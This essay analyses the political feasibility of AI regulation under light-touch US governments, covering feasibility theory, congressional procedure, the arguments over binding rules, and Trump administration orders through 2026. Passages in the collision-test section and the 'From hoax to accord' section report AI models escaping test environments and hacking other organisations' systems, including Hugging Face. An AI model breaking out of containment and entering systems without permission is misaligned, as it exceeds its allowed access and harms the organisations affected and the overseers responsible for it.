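# Political feasibility of AI regulation under governments that favour light-touch rules

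## What political feasibility means and who decides on AI rules

Political feasibility is the likelihood that a government will adopt a proposal if its supporters make a competent attempt, given who holds power. It has become a pressing question for AI because some governments, above all that of the United States since January 2025, favour light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law, voluntary commitments and narrow rules instead of broad binding requirements. Anyone who wants such a government to restrict AI, meaning to impose a binding limit or duty on those who develop or deploy it, has to persuade people who distrust such restrictions in general. Feasibility also depends heavily on which body decides. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey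 from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on them.

### What "feasible" means

In everyday political talk, "infeasible" can mean unpopular, costly, badly timed or just unwelcome to the speaker. The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone objected to this loose usage in *On the notion of political feasibility* (1975). He held that a proposal is feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and that an analyst who calls one infeasible should be ready to name the constraint it violates.

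Majone sorted political constraints into three groups, and an AI bill can run into any of them. Political resources such as votes, staff time, favours owed and money are limited. Distributional constraints concern who bears the burden of a bill and who benefits. A duty on five large developers would draw opposition from different groups than a duty on every hospital with a chatbot. Institutional constraints include the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A sponsor who is short of votes needs allies, while one who faces opposition from the groups a bill would burden may do better to redraft it, though redrafting cannot change the Senate's rules.

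In an article of 2012 the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, started from the rough idea that an outcome counts as feasible when people have it in their power to make it happen. They gave the word two senses. In the binary sense, a proposal is feasible unless it breaks a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or of nature. In the scalar sense, proposals are more or less feasible, depending on how probable success is if the people concerned try, given softer constraints such as institutions and culture. Nearly every dispute about AI legislation concerns the scalar sense, which one can write as a conditional probability:

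feasibility = P(adoption | a competent attempt by these supporters, under present conditions)

The condition after the bar can make a bill's feasibility differ from its overall probability of passing. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing if its sponsors push hard and no chance if they don't, and there is a 20% chance that they will. A forecaster should put the probability of passage at 10%. The bill's feasibility is still 50%, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to push.

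In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva argues that the account survives four objections: that the line between hard and soft constraints is false, that the account neglects intentional action, and that its notion of feasibility over time (whether people can reach a goal later through steps they take now) is incoherent and overlooks the limits of knowledge. The last objection matters most for AI bills. Nobody can observe the probability that Congress will pass a law it has never voted on, so any figure is a judgement, and one election can make it useless.

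### Adoption, effect and durability

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of research on why some ideas become policy, distinguishes adoption from implementation because there is often a gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it gets. AI rules raise three separate questions: whether a rule can be adopted, whether it would work, and whether it would survive a change of government.

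Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's well-known study of a federal development programme in Oakland, California, illustrates the gap between a policy's adoption and its effect. Congress had passed the law and supplied the money, yet officials struggled to spend it because so many steps needed somebody else's agreement. Immergut (2006), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Policy*, recounts their formula. If the chance of agreement at each decision point is 0.9, the chance of agreement at all N points is 0.9^N, which falls below one half at seven points. The formula assumes that each decision is independent of the others, which is seldom true in practice. Immergut doubts that procedure alone explains the result. The agency had picked Oakland because local politics there was weak and it expected little resistance, but it then found few local leaders able to get things done.

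The three answers differ for the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of the three serious frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft therefore scores well on effect, although most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time in this field. Its chances of adoption are much weaker because it has only one Republican backer. Durability would be its best feature, since a later president could not cancel the statute without a new act of Congress, which would face the same hurdles. That president could still leave the regulator short of staff or decline to use the powers.

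### Why timing matters

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published an account of policy change in the American federal government. He argued that problems, proposals and politics move separately, as three "streams", and that major change becomes possible only when they meet. He rejected the view that a politician identifies a problem, officials work up the options and the politician picks the best. Scholars have since applied his account well beyond the United States. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) cites a count of 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries.

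Problems gain and lose attention quickly, because politicians can seriously consider only a fraction of the issues they might. A disaster helps a problem get attention, though mainly when it confirms a worry that people already have. Proposals take far longer to develop. Congressional staff, academics and interest groups circulate drafts and trim them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians, a process Kingdon called "softening". The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from organised groups and, often decisively, a change of government or of the balance in Congress. When problems, proposals and politics align, a "window of opportunity" opens. Most windows close unused because attention moves on before anyone can write a good law from scratch, so experienced advocates draft the bill before the crisis.

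In September 2026, for example, Congress had a problem to address and several bipartisan proposals, among others, but the politics were unfavourable. AI companies had just issued dire warnings about the national security risks of their own models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none of the proposals had a critical mass of support. The president opposed restrictions, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted companies to regulate themselves.

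Kingdon's original account deals mainly with how an issue reaches the agenda. Some later scholars whom Signé reviews divide the process into two windows, one in which a problem is matched with a proposal and another in which politicians bargain over adoption. AI reached the agenda well before 2026 but has stalled at the bargaining stage. Signé also describes a 2024 study by Schiff that complicates the role of public concern. It found that policymakers' attention to AI followed attention on social media when people there discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

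The theory is a weak forecasting tool because it is always easy to say afterwards that the streams met. Cairney and Zahariadis call it a flexible metaphor and accept that significant change is hard to predict. The theory is more useful as a checklist of what a campaign still lacks.

### Who can say no

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. Immergut, who developed the concept in the early 1990s, defines it more strictly, as an arena that has the legal power to block a government's bill and is likely to use it. An upper house that must approve every bill is a veto point in this sense only when a majority other than the government's controls it, so an election can create or remove a veto point without any change to the constitution. George Tsebelis's broader theory is about "veto players", meaning everyone whose agreement a law needs. He predicts that change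 gets harder as their number grows and their views diverge. Tests of these theories have given mixed results, partly because the effect of institutions depends on which parties are in power.

Both theories assume a government that wants to pass something. Under a light-touch government, the executive itself often objects to AI restrictions, and every veto point makes the status quo harder to change, which at federal level means few rules. Veto points also protect existing rules. A president who dislikes California's AI law cannot repeal it, and the surest way to displace it is an act of Congress, which has to clear the same veto points as any restriction.

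### From committee to signature

An American bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, and the committee's chair decides whether to take it up. Most bills never leave committee. Those that do are not guaranteed a vote of the full chamber. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Leaders of the majority party control the floor schedule, so a Speaker who dislikes a bill can usually stop it by not scheduling a vote. A majority of members can force a vote through a discharge petition, but this requires some members of the Speaker's own party to defy their leaders in public. On the floor, a bill needs a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part.

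Bills are harder to pass in the Senate, where a minority can refuse to end debate, a practice known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the other 59 support. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, notes that a senator once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but now only has to object. Democrats gained nine seats in the 2026 elections but will still be four votes short of 60.

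The filibuster is not in the Constitution, and a simple majority of senators could end it by setting a new precedent, a step known as the nuclear option. Both parties have used it to end the filibuster for nominations. In January 2022 Democrats tried to loosen the rule for voting rights legislation, but two of their senators joined the Republicans to defeat the change. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the party remains divided over whether to try again.

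Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators on the Democratic side, an override would need at least eleven Republican senators. Ending the filibuster would therefore not help a bill that Trump was determined to veto, and Mesa points out that he keeps the veto until January 2029.

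### Other routes to a binding rule

Advocates who cannot get through one institution often try another. Political scientists call this "venue shopping", and the American system offers plenty of venues.

**Reconciliation** is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending and tax measures with a simple majority. Republicans turned to it in spring 2026 to fund two immigration agencies over Democratic opposition, The Public's Radio reported. Its main limit is the Byrd Rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is incidental to some other purpose. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether a provision breaks the rule, and keeping one that does takes 60 votes. A licence requirement for frontier models would almost certainly be struck out, but a tax on computing power would have a better chance. The president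 can still veto the finished bill.

**Must-pass bills** are those that Congress expects to enact every year, such as the defense authorization. Sponsors attach other measures to them because a senator who would block a standalone AI bill may hesitate to block the whole defense bill, even though the voting thresholds are the same. But a small group of negotiators settles the final text and can drop a provision late and with little explanation.

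**Executive orders** need no vote. The president can use them to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but not to give agencies new ones. The next president can withdraw them, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on the first day of his new term in January 2025. Executive action can still put pressure on companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, set frontier developers a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A later president could drop that demand without Congress's approval.

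States can regulate AI wherever federal law leaves them room. According to AEI, the California, New York and Illinois statutes focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal law on the same subject could displace them, which is called preemption. In 2026 a bipartisan House bill combined duties on large developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Roll Call reported that the preemption made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and some AI safety advocates.

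**Courts** can bind companies when someone wins a lawsuit under existing law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column in which the technology journalist Casey Newton recalls that Congress never produced meaningful regulation of social media, and the job fell mainly to judges and juries. A lawsuit needs no legislative majority, but it usually comes after the harm, and judges can decide only the cases brought to them. Courts can also strike down restrictions that legislatures have passed.

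### The position in December 2026

There is still no comprehensive federal law on frontier models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bracy (2026) explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that this gives them the committee chairs and subpoena power. President Trump opposes robust regulation and can veto whatever they pass. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for light-touch legislation that addresses the core concerns. A stronger bill would need Trump's signature too, or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto.

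## The case for light-touch AI rules and the replies to it

Any bill to regulate AI has to overcome opposition from people who think binding rules do more harm than good. Two of the best known are Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the venture investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar". Much of their reasoning comes from think tanks such as Cato, and many of the cost figures come from trade groups.

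Supporters of light-touch AI rules argue that binding rules slow innovation, that a slower United States would lose its lead over China, that differing state laws multiply compliance costs, that existing law already covers most harms, and that regulators know too little to write good rules. An opponent of a bill may care about only one of these arguments, so the bill's sponsor should find out which.

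### Binding rules slow innovation

The strongest numbers in the case for light-touch rules come from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, makes app developers ask permission before they use people's data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter disappeared in the year before the rules took effect, and 600,000 a quarter just afterwards, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47%.

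The apps that vanished had together held only about 3.3% of the market, so their loss hurt few users. The fall in entry is more serious because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Halving the number of new apps therefore removes successes as well as failures, and the later cohorts contained 40% fewer successful apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR cut consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run. That estimate leaves out the value of privacy. It also concerns a law that covered almost anyone with an app that used personal data, so it is weak evidence about a duty on a few companies the size of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026.

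In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that clear rules often help innovation because they reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, similarly argues in DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* that uncertainty about the rules does more harm than complicated compliance.

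Advocates of light-touch rules also want certainty, but they think restraint can provide it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional hearing called *AI at a Crossroads* that restrained federal policies on online commerce and speech in the late 1990s provided that certainty and helped the internet industry grow. The industry did grow, but the cause is less clear because there was no comparable American internet industry under stricter rules.

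### A slower United States loses its lead to China

Cruz told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the race with China was "existential to the future of the American economy". In the remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he warned that a Chinese victory risked a world order built on surveillance and coercion. In August 2026, Sacks used the same argument against a proposed federal AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He said models would have to wait for approval while China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling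 for rules on AI* likewise describes an extensive Chinese framework for AI risks. These replies answer the claim that China leaves AI alone, but they don't fully answer Sacks, because labelling rules don't delay new models.

Abiri disputes the idea that a lead lasts long enough to be worth the sacrifice. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures from 2025. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models still trailed the American frontier by some months. Light-touch advocates can use the same evidence to argue that a country with a thin lead has less room for delay.

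The dispute then depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause. A licence that held up every major release for three months could use up much of a lead measured in months, while a duty to publish a safety plan would hardly affect it. Opponents often assume that all regulation would cause delays like the licence's, and supporters often assume that it would all be as light as the safety plan.

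The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different reply in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). Nobody would have postponed the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because American pollution harms Americans and cutting it benefits them whatever China does. The same reasoning applies to AI-enabled fraud or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. It is less persuasive for dangers that a foreign model could cause just as easily. Sunstein argues, though, that American emissions cuts benefit Americans even on climate change, where other countries' emissions matter a great deal.

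### Differing state laws multiply compliance costs

Sacks has described the states as "going in fifty different directions" and cited about 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills introduced in 2025, almost double the 634 in 2024. Only 144 of them became law, and most of those put no duties on AI companies.

Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, makes this case in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). Using a slightly earlier count of 136 laws enacted in 2025, he reports that 26 directly regulated AI companies. He also reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, in 12 states, had rules specific to developers or deployers. Many of the rest fund university programmes or govern how state agencies use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State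 AI* looked at a narrower group, 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies, and found that 20 had passed. States continued to pass AI laws in 2026, with 109 in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states a year earlier, according to Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork*.

The advocates' best answer is that one harsh law can be enough. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, point out that a company operating nationwide in effect has to follow the strictest state's rules. The most striking example is Tennessee's SB 1493, which makes it a felony to knowingly train AI for purposes such as simulating human conversation or providing emotional support, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. People can sue for $150,000, and courts can order a company to shut down or retrain the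 model. Engine lobbies for startups and describes the law as an opponent would, but a felony charge over a training decision would worry any chatbot company with customers in Tennessee.

The cost estimates are much weaker than this example. The Chamber's main estimate is that rules like Colorado's, applied nationwide, could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination, and legislators later delayed its start to June 2026. The Chamber extrapolated from a study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market research group, which projected about 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado. The institute got that number from an economic model, using an unmeasured assumption that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. The Chamber started from a 1%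 fall in productivity, which it says the institute projected but which appears to be the same assumed 1%.

The institute also modelled the effect on developers. It applied the drop in venture capital deals that researchers had found after the GDPR to Colorado's venture investment, and estimated a loss of 328 to 764 jobs. Its headline figure of 30,359 lost jobs depends on assuming that the whole technology sector's contribution to growth falls by 40%. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, a 2026 opinion article in the Colorado Sun that the state's chamber of commerce reposted, cited a loss of 30,000 jobs "by one estimate" without giving the source or the worst-case assumption behind it.

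Other popular cost estimates have little to do with state AI laws. Huddleston (2025), of Cato, cites costs of over $1 trillion by 2032 for a patchwork of state laws and $55 billion for California's alone, but both figures are for privacy laws. The Chamber's estimate of nearly $16,000 a year for a small Californian business includes privacy and cybersecurity rules. The App Association (2025), a trade group, says compliance makes up 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. This matches an estimate for the EU's AI Act of €29,277 a year on a product that costs €170,000 to develop. The association concedes, in a statement quoted by S&P Global, that the full economic impact of the American patchwork "remains uncertain".

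The claim that small firms suffer most is better supported, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulated two companies that each paid $200,000 a year in fixed compliance costs. When that cost tripled, the company with $2 million in revenue went from a 13% operating margin to a 7% loss, while the one with $20 million fell from 22% to 20%. Wu and Liu ran a self-driving startup and estimated its compliance costs at $344,000 per project, more than twice its research spending. They blamed the lack of a standard process in China, Europe and Japan, and proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

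Even if the patchwork of state laws were proven to be a problem, that would call for uniform rules, which need not be light. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically put a substantive federal rule in place. Huddleston also accepts that if regulation proves necessary, the framework should be federal.

### Existing law already covers most harms

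"Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," Cruz told the same hearing. The fullest scholarly defence of this view is *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in which the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that new technology arrives in a world that already has laws on negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection. His example is websites that show fake countdown timers or hide a pre-ticked box for a recurring subscription. The common law of fraud forbids intentional deception in any form, and the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices even without proof of intent. In his view, a special statute would add compliance costs and give lobbyists a chance to renegotiate settled principles.

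Relying on lawsuits works well for harms with an identifiable victim and a culprit who can pay. It works less well when the victim never learns that an AI system was involved, when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay, or when a dangerous failure hurts nobody. Cities inspect restaurant kitchens even though customers can sue a restaurant that poisons them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Kahn thinks this is still true at the federal level.

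State legislatures have also found gaps. Hayden notes that Utah and California have passed laws that stop companies from escaping liability by claiming that an AI system acted autonomously. Dickinson could accept this kind of clarification, since he thinks legal change should be rare, modest and general.

Some advocates of relying on existing law also support exemptions from it. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that obstruct AI, on condition that they mitigate risks to health and consumers. Lawfare reports that business groups already have rules in mind for waivers, including 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models and transport rules that assume a human operator. Internet companies also had special legal protection during the internet boom. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online companies from liability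 for what their users post, and Dickinson treats it as an example of what goes wrong when lawmakers favour one technology. The sponsor of an AI bill can therefore ask opponents who rely on existing law whether courts should be free to apply all of it to AI developers, since an opponent who says no is asking for an exemption.

### Regulators know too little, and early rules serve incumbents

Huddleston, of Cato, says the problem is that law is static while technology is dynamic. Londono, also of Cato, wants to avoid rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. Dickinson traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to direct a society is scattered among its members and that no central body can collect it.

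When Colorado estimated the cost of its 2024 AI law, it assumed that agencies would ask for money if they decided to deploy AI systems the law covered. Then software companies added generative AI to products the agencies already used. By 2026 the state's technology office was cataloguing these features and assessing their risks, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly.

The second half of the premise concerns who benefits from early rules. "Regulatory capture" is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg. By April 2026 he conceded that the company's motives might be ideological. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that he still called it capture because the rules would create "moats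 that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Neither man is neutral, since Amodei runs a company those rules would govern and Sacks comes from venture capital. But Amodei has the better argument on direct costs, because exempt firms have no forms to fill in. Engine's policy staff told S&P Global that New York's audit and transparency requirements for foundation models would indirectly make it harder for startups to develop products, because many build on these general-purpose models. They may be right, but they gave no figure for the effect.

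Uncertainty about AI is also a poor reason to do nothing, because if officials can't predict how a model will behave, they can't rule out that it will cause serious harm. Uncertainty is a strong objection to detailed technical standards, which may be obsolete within a year, but a weak objection to a duty to give the government information.

### What the argument does not reach

Even if all five premises hold, they do not rule out every restriction. Export controls on advanced chips slow China down, so the race argument supports them. Narrow criminal bans punish misuse without restricting ordinary development. The Chamber endorses the Take It Down Act, a federal law against exploitative deepfake images, and Cruz's own framework includes action against AI-enabled fraud and scams. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects to many state AI bills but accepts in *The Commerce Clause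 in the Age of AI* that states should police harmful uses within their borders. The case for light-touch rules does count against a ban that covers normal product design, as Tennessee's does.

Security testing limited to a few large developers costs small firms nothing directly, and it delays a release only if the company has to wait for the result. The Trump administration has at times gone further than testing. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Kahn reports.

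### The collision test

A sponsor can test any draft rule by asking which premise of the case for light-touch rules each clause conflicts with, and whether different wording would serve the same purpose without the conflict. If no wording would, redrafting won't help, and the sponsor has to win the argument or find the votes elsewhere.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A legislator could respond, for example, with an incident-reporting bill that requires everyone who develops or deploys AI to report any malfunction to a new federal agency within 24 hours and stop using the system until the agency clears it.

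| Premise | Collision in the first draft | Redraft | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules slow innovation | Companies must stop work and wait for clearance | Require a report but no pause | Some staff time |
| China would overtake | Pauses help Chinese rivals, and published reports could expose weaknesses | Keep security details confidential, with no pause | Very little |
| State laws multiply costs | California, New York and Illinois already have reporting rules for frontier developers | Write one form that satisfies federal and state rules | Duplication, unless the states agree or Congress overrides them |
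| Existing law suffices | The duty covers ordinary faults that courts and other regulators already handle | Cover only serious security failures, including near misses | Some overlap |
| Regulators know too little, and incumbents gain | A new agency applies a fixed definition to every small firm | Use an existing body, exempt small firms and make the definition expire after two years | Incidents at small firms go unreported |

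The redrafted duty would require a handful of developers to report serious failures to a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. These reports would give officials some of the knowledge that Hayek's followers say they lack, so opponents who sincerely make that argument should find this version hard to reject.

Drafting can't fully resolve the conflict with state laws. A common form helps only if the three states accept it, and overriding their rules would lose the bill the support of people who want to keep those rules. The redraft also drops the power to halt a dangerous system. A sponsor who considers that power essential will have to defend it against Sacks's objection about queues, because any version of the power makes a company wait.

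## How the Trump administration makes AI policy

The Trump administration has made almost all of its AI policy without Congress, through executive orders, purchasing rules, voluntary agreements with companies and, at times, direct action against a single product. These tools suit a government that distrusts regulation because they let it respond to a new danger within weeks and drop the response just as quickly.

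Between January 2025 and December 2026, the administration went from dismantling federal oversight of AI developers to asking developers to accept some oversight. It still has not imposed a general safety duty on them, with a penalty for breaking it.

### Removing Biden's rules

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) mostly gave instructions to agencies, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order on his first day back in office.

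Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says that in its first year the administration systematically dismantled every meaningful safety effort that Biden's officials had built. This slightly overstates the case, since Biden's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, CAISI.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is mostly a list of tasks for federal agencies and places almost no duties on private companies. The first part aims to remove regulatory barriers, promote open models and widen access to computing power, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One task was to ask the public which federal rules were holding AI back. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, expected agencies to carry out the plan within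 six to twelve months. The plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, though developers could decline to take part.

That summer, Trump signed an order against federal purchases of "woke" AI systems, meaning those that slant their answers towards ideas such as diversity and inclusion. According to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, this was the only kind of regulation the president sought from the industry at the time. Companies willing to give up federal sales could ignore the order. It is still a useful precedent for supporters of safety rules, because it shows that a deregulatory president will use the government's buying power to influence how companies build models.

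In December 2025, the administration issued an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework to Congress.

### Mythos and the fight over a new order

A model that was very good at hacking changed the administration's position. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software. Officials had reason to want to see such models first, because anyone who can find a flaw can repair it or exploit it.

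Early proposals were much tougher than the final order. Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models, according to the Miami Herald, and Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made review mandatory. People at the leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

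Senior officials disagreed about how far to go. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three camps, citing Politico's anonymous sources. David Sacks wanted to protect innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who largely got their way, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

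Trump nearly refused to sign even that order. In late May, the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Less than two weeks after the postponement, senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, two officials told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). Trump signed the order on June 2, with the period cut to 30 days.

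Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter review period the industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight. The victory was fairly small, because a 90-day limit matters little to a company that can refuse review. The industry gained more when mandatory review was dropped, which happened before the shorter period was discussed.

### What the June 2026 order requires

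The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is binding on agencies but voluntary for companies. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military, intelligence and civilian computer systems. The Treasury had the same time to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

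Agencies then had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI systems can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

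Under the text, the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. WIRED instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that hands over its model for a single day would still be within the terms.

The definition of a covered model depends entirely on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security and left out wider AI safety. CAISI received no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. But the text requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary through the National Institute of Standards and Technology,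 CAISI's parent body, so CAISI's staff may have some influence.

A developer that stays out of the voluntary framework faces no penalty. The order also does not allow its section on frontier models to be read as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot reinterpret the framework as a licensing requirement, though Congress could still create one.

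The order is firmer about criminals, directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This follows the light-touch view that existing law covers most harms. But the hacking and fraud statutes generally require intent, so they are a poor fit when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

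Londono, the Cato analyst, worried that the order could let officials weaponise their say over who gets early access. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked Congress to write the review into law and make it compulsory, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

The administration met or nearly met its 60-day deadline, which fell on Saturday, August 1. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the following Monday that the framework was final. The official gave no details of its contents. Industry representatives were due at the White House on Tuesday to discuss it.

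The temporary restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, also in June, had more force than anything in the order. Such a restriction applies to one company and one product, and gives other developers no rule to plan around. People who oppose regulation because it is unpredictable have good reason to dislike governing this way too.

### From "hoax" to accord

Over the summer AI agents began to cause security incidents of a kind that the June order barely covered. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta reported an incident of its own. By September the heads of some AI companies were suggesting that the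 industry slow down.

Trump at first publicly dismissed the fears as a "hoax", and on September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that Trump was claiming sole authority to regulate AI. Republican leaders in Congress did not challenge him directly, but they did not rule out a role for Congress. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", but still asked for a light touch.

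Fifteen days later Trump signed a safety agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord takes its name from an order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

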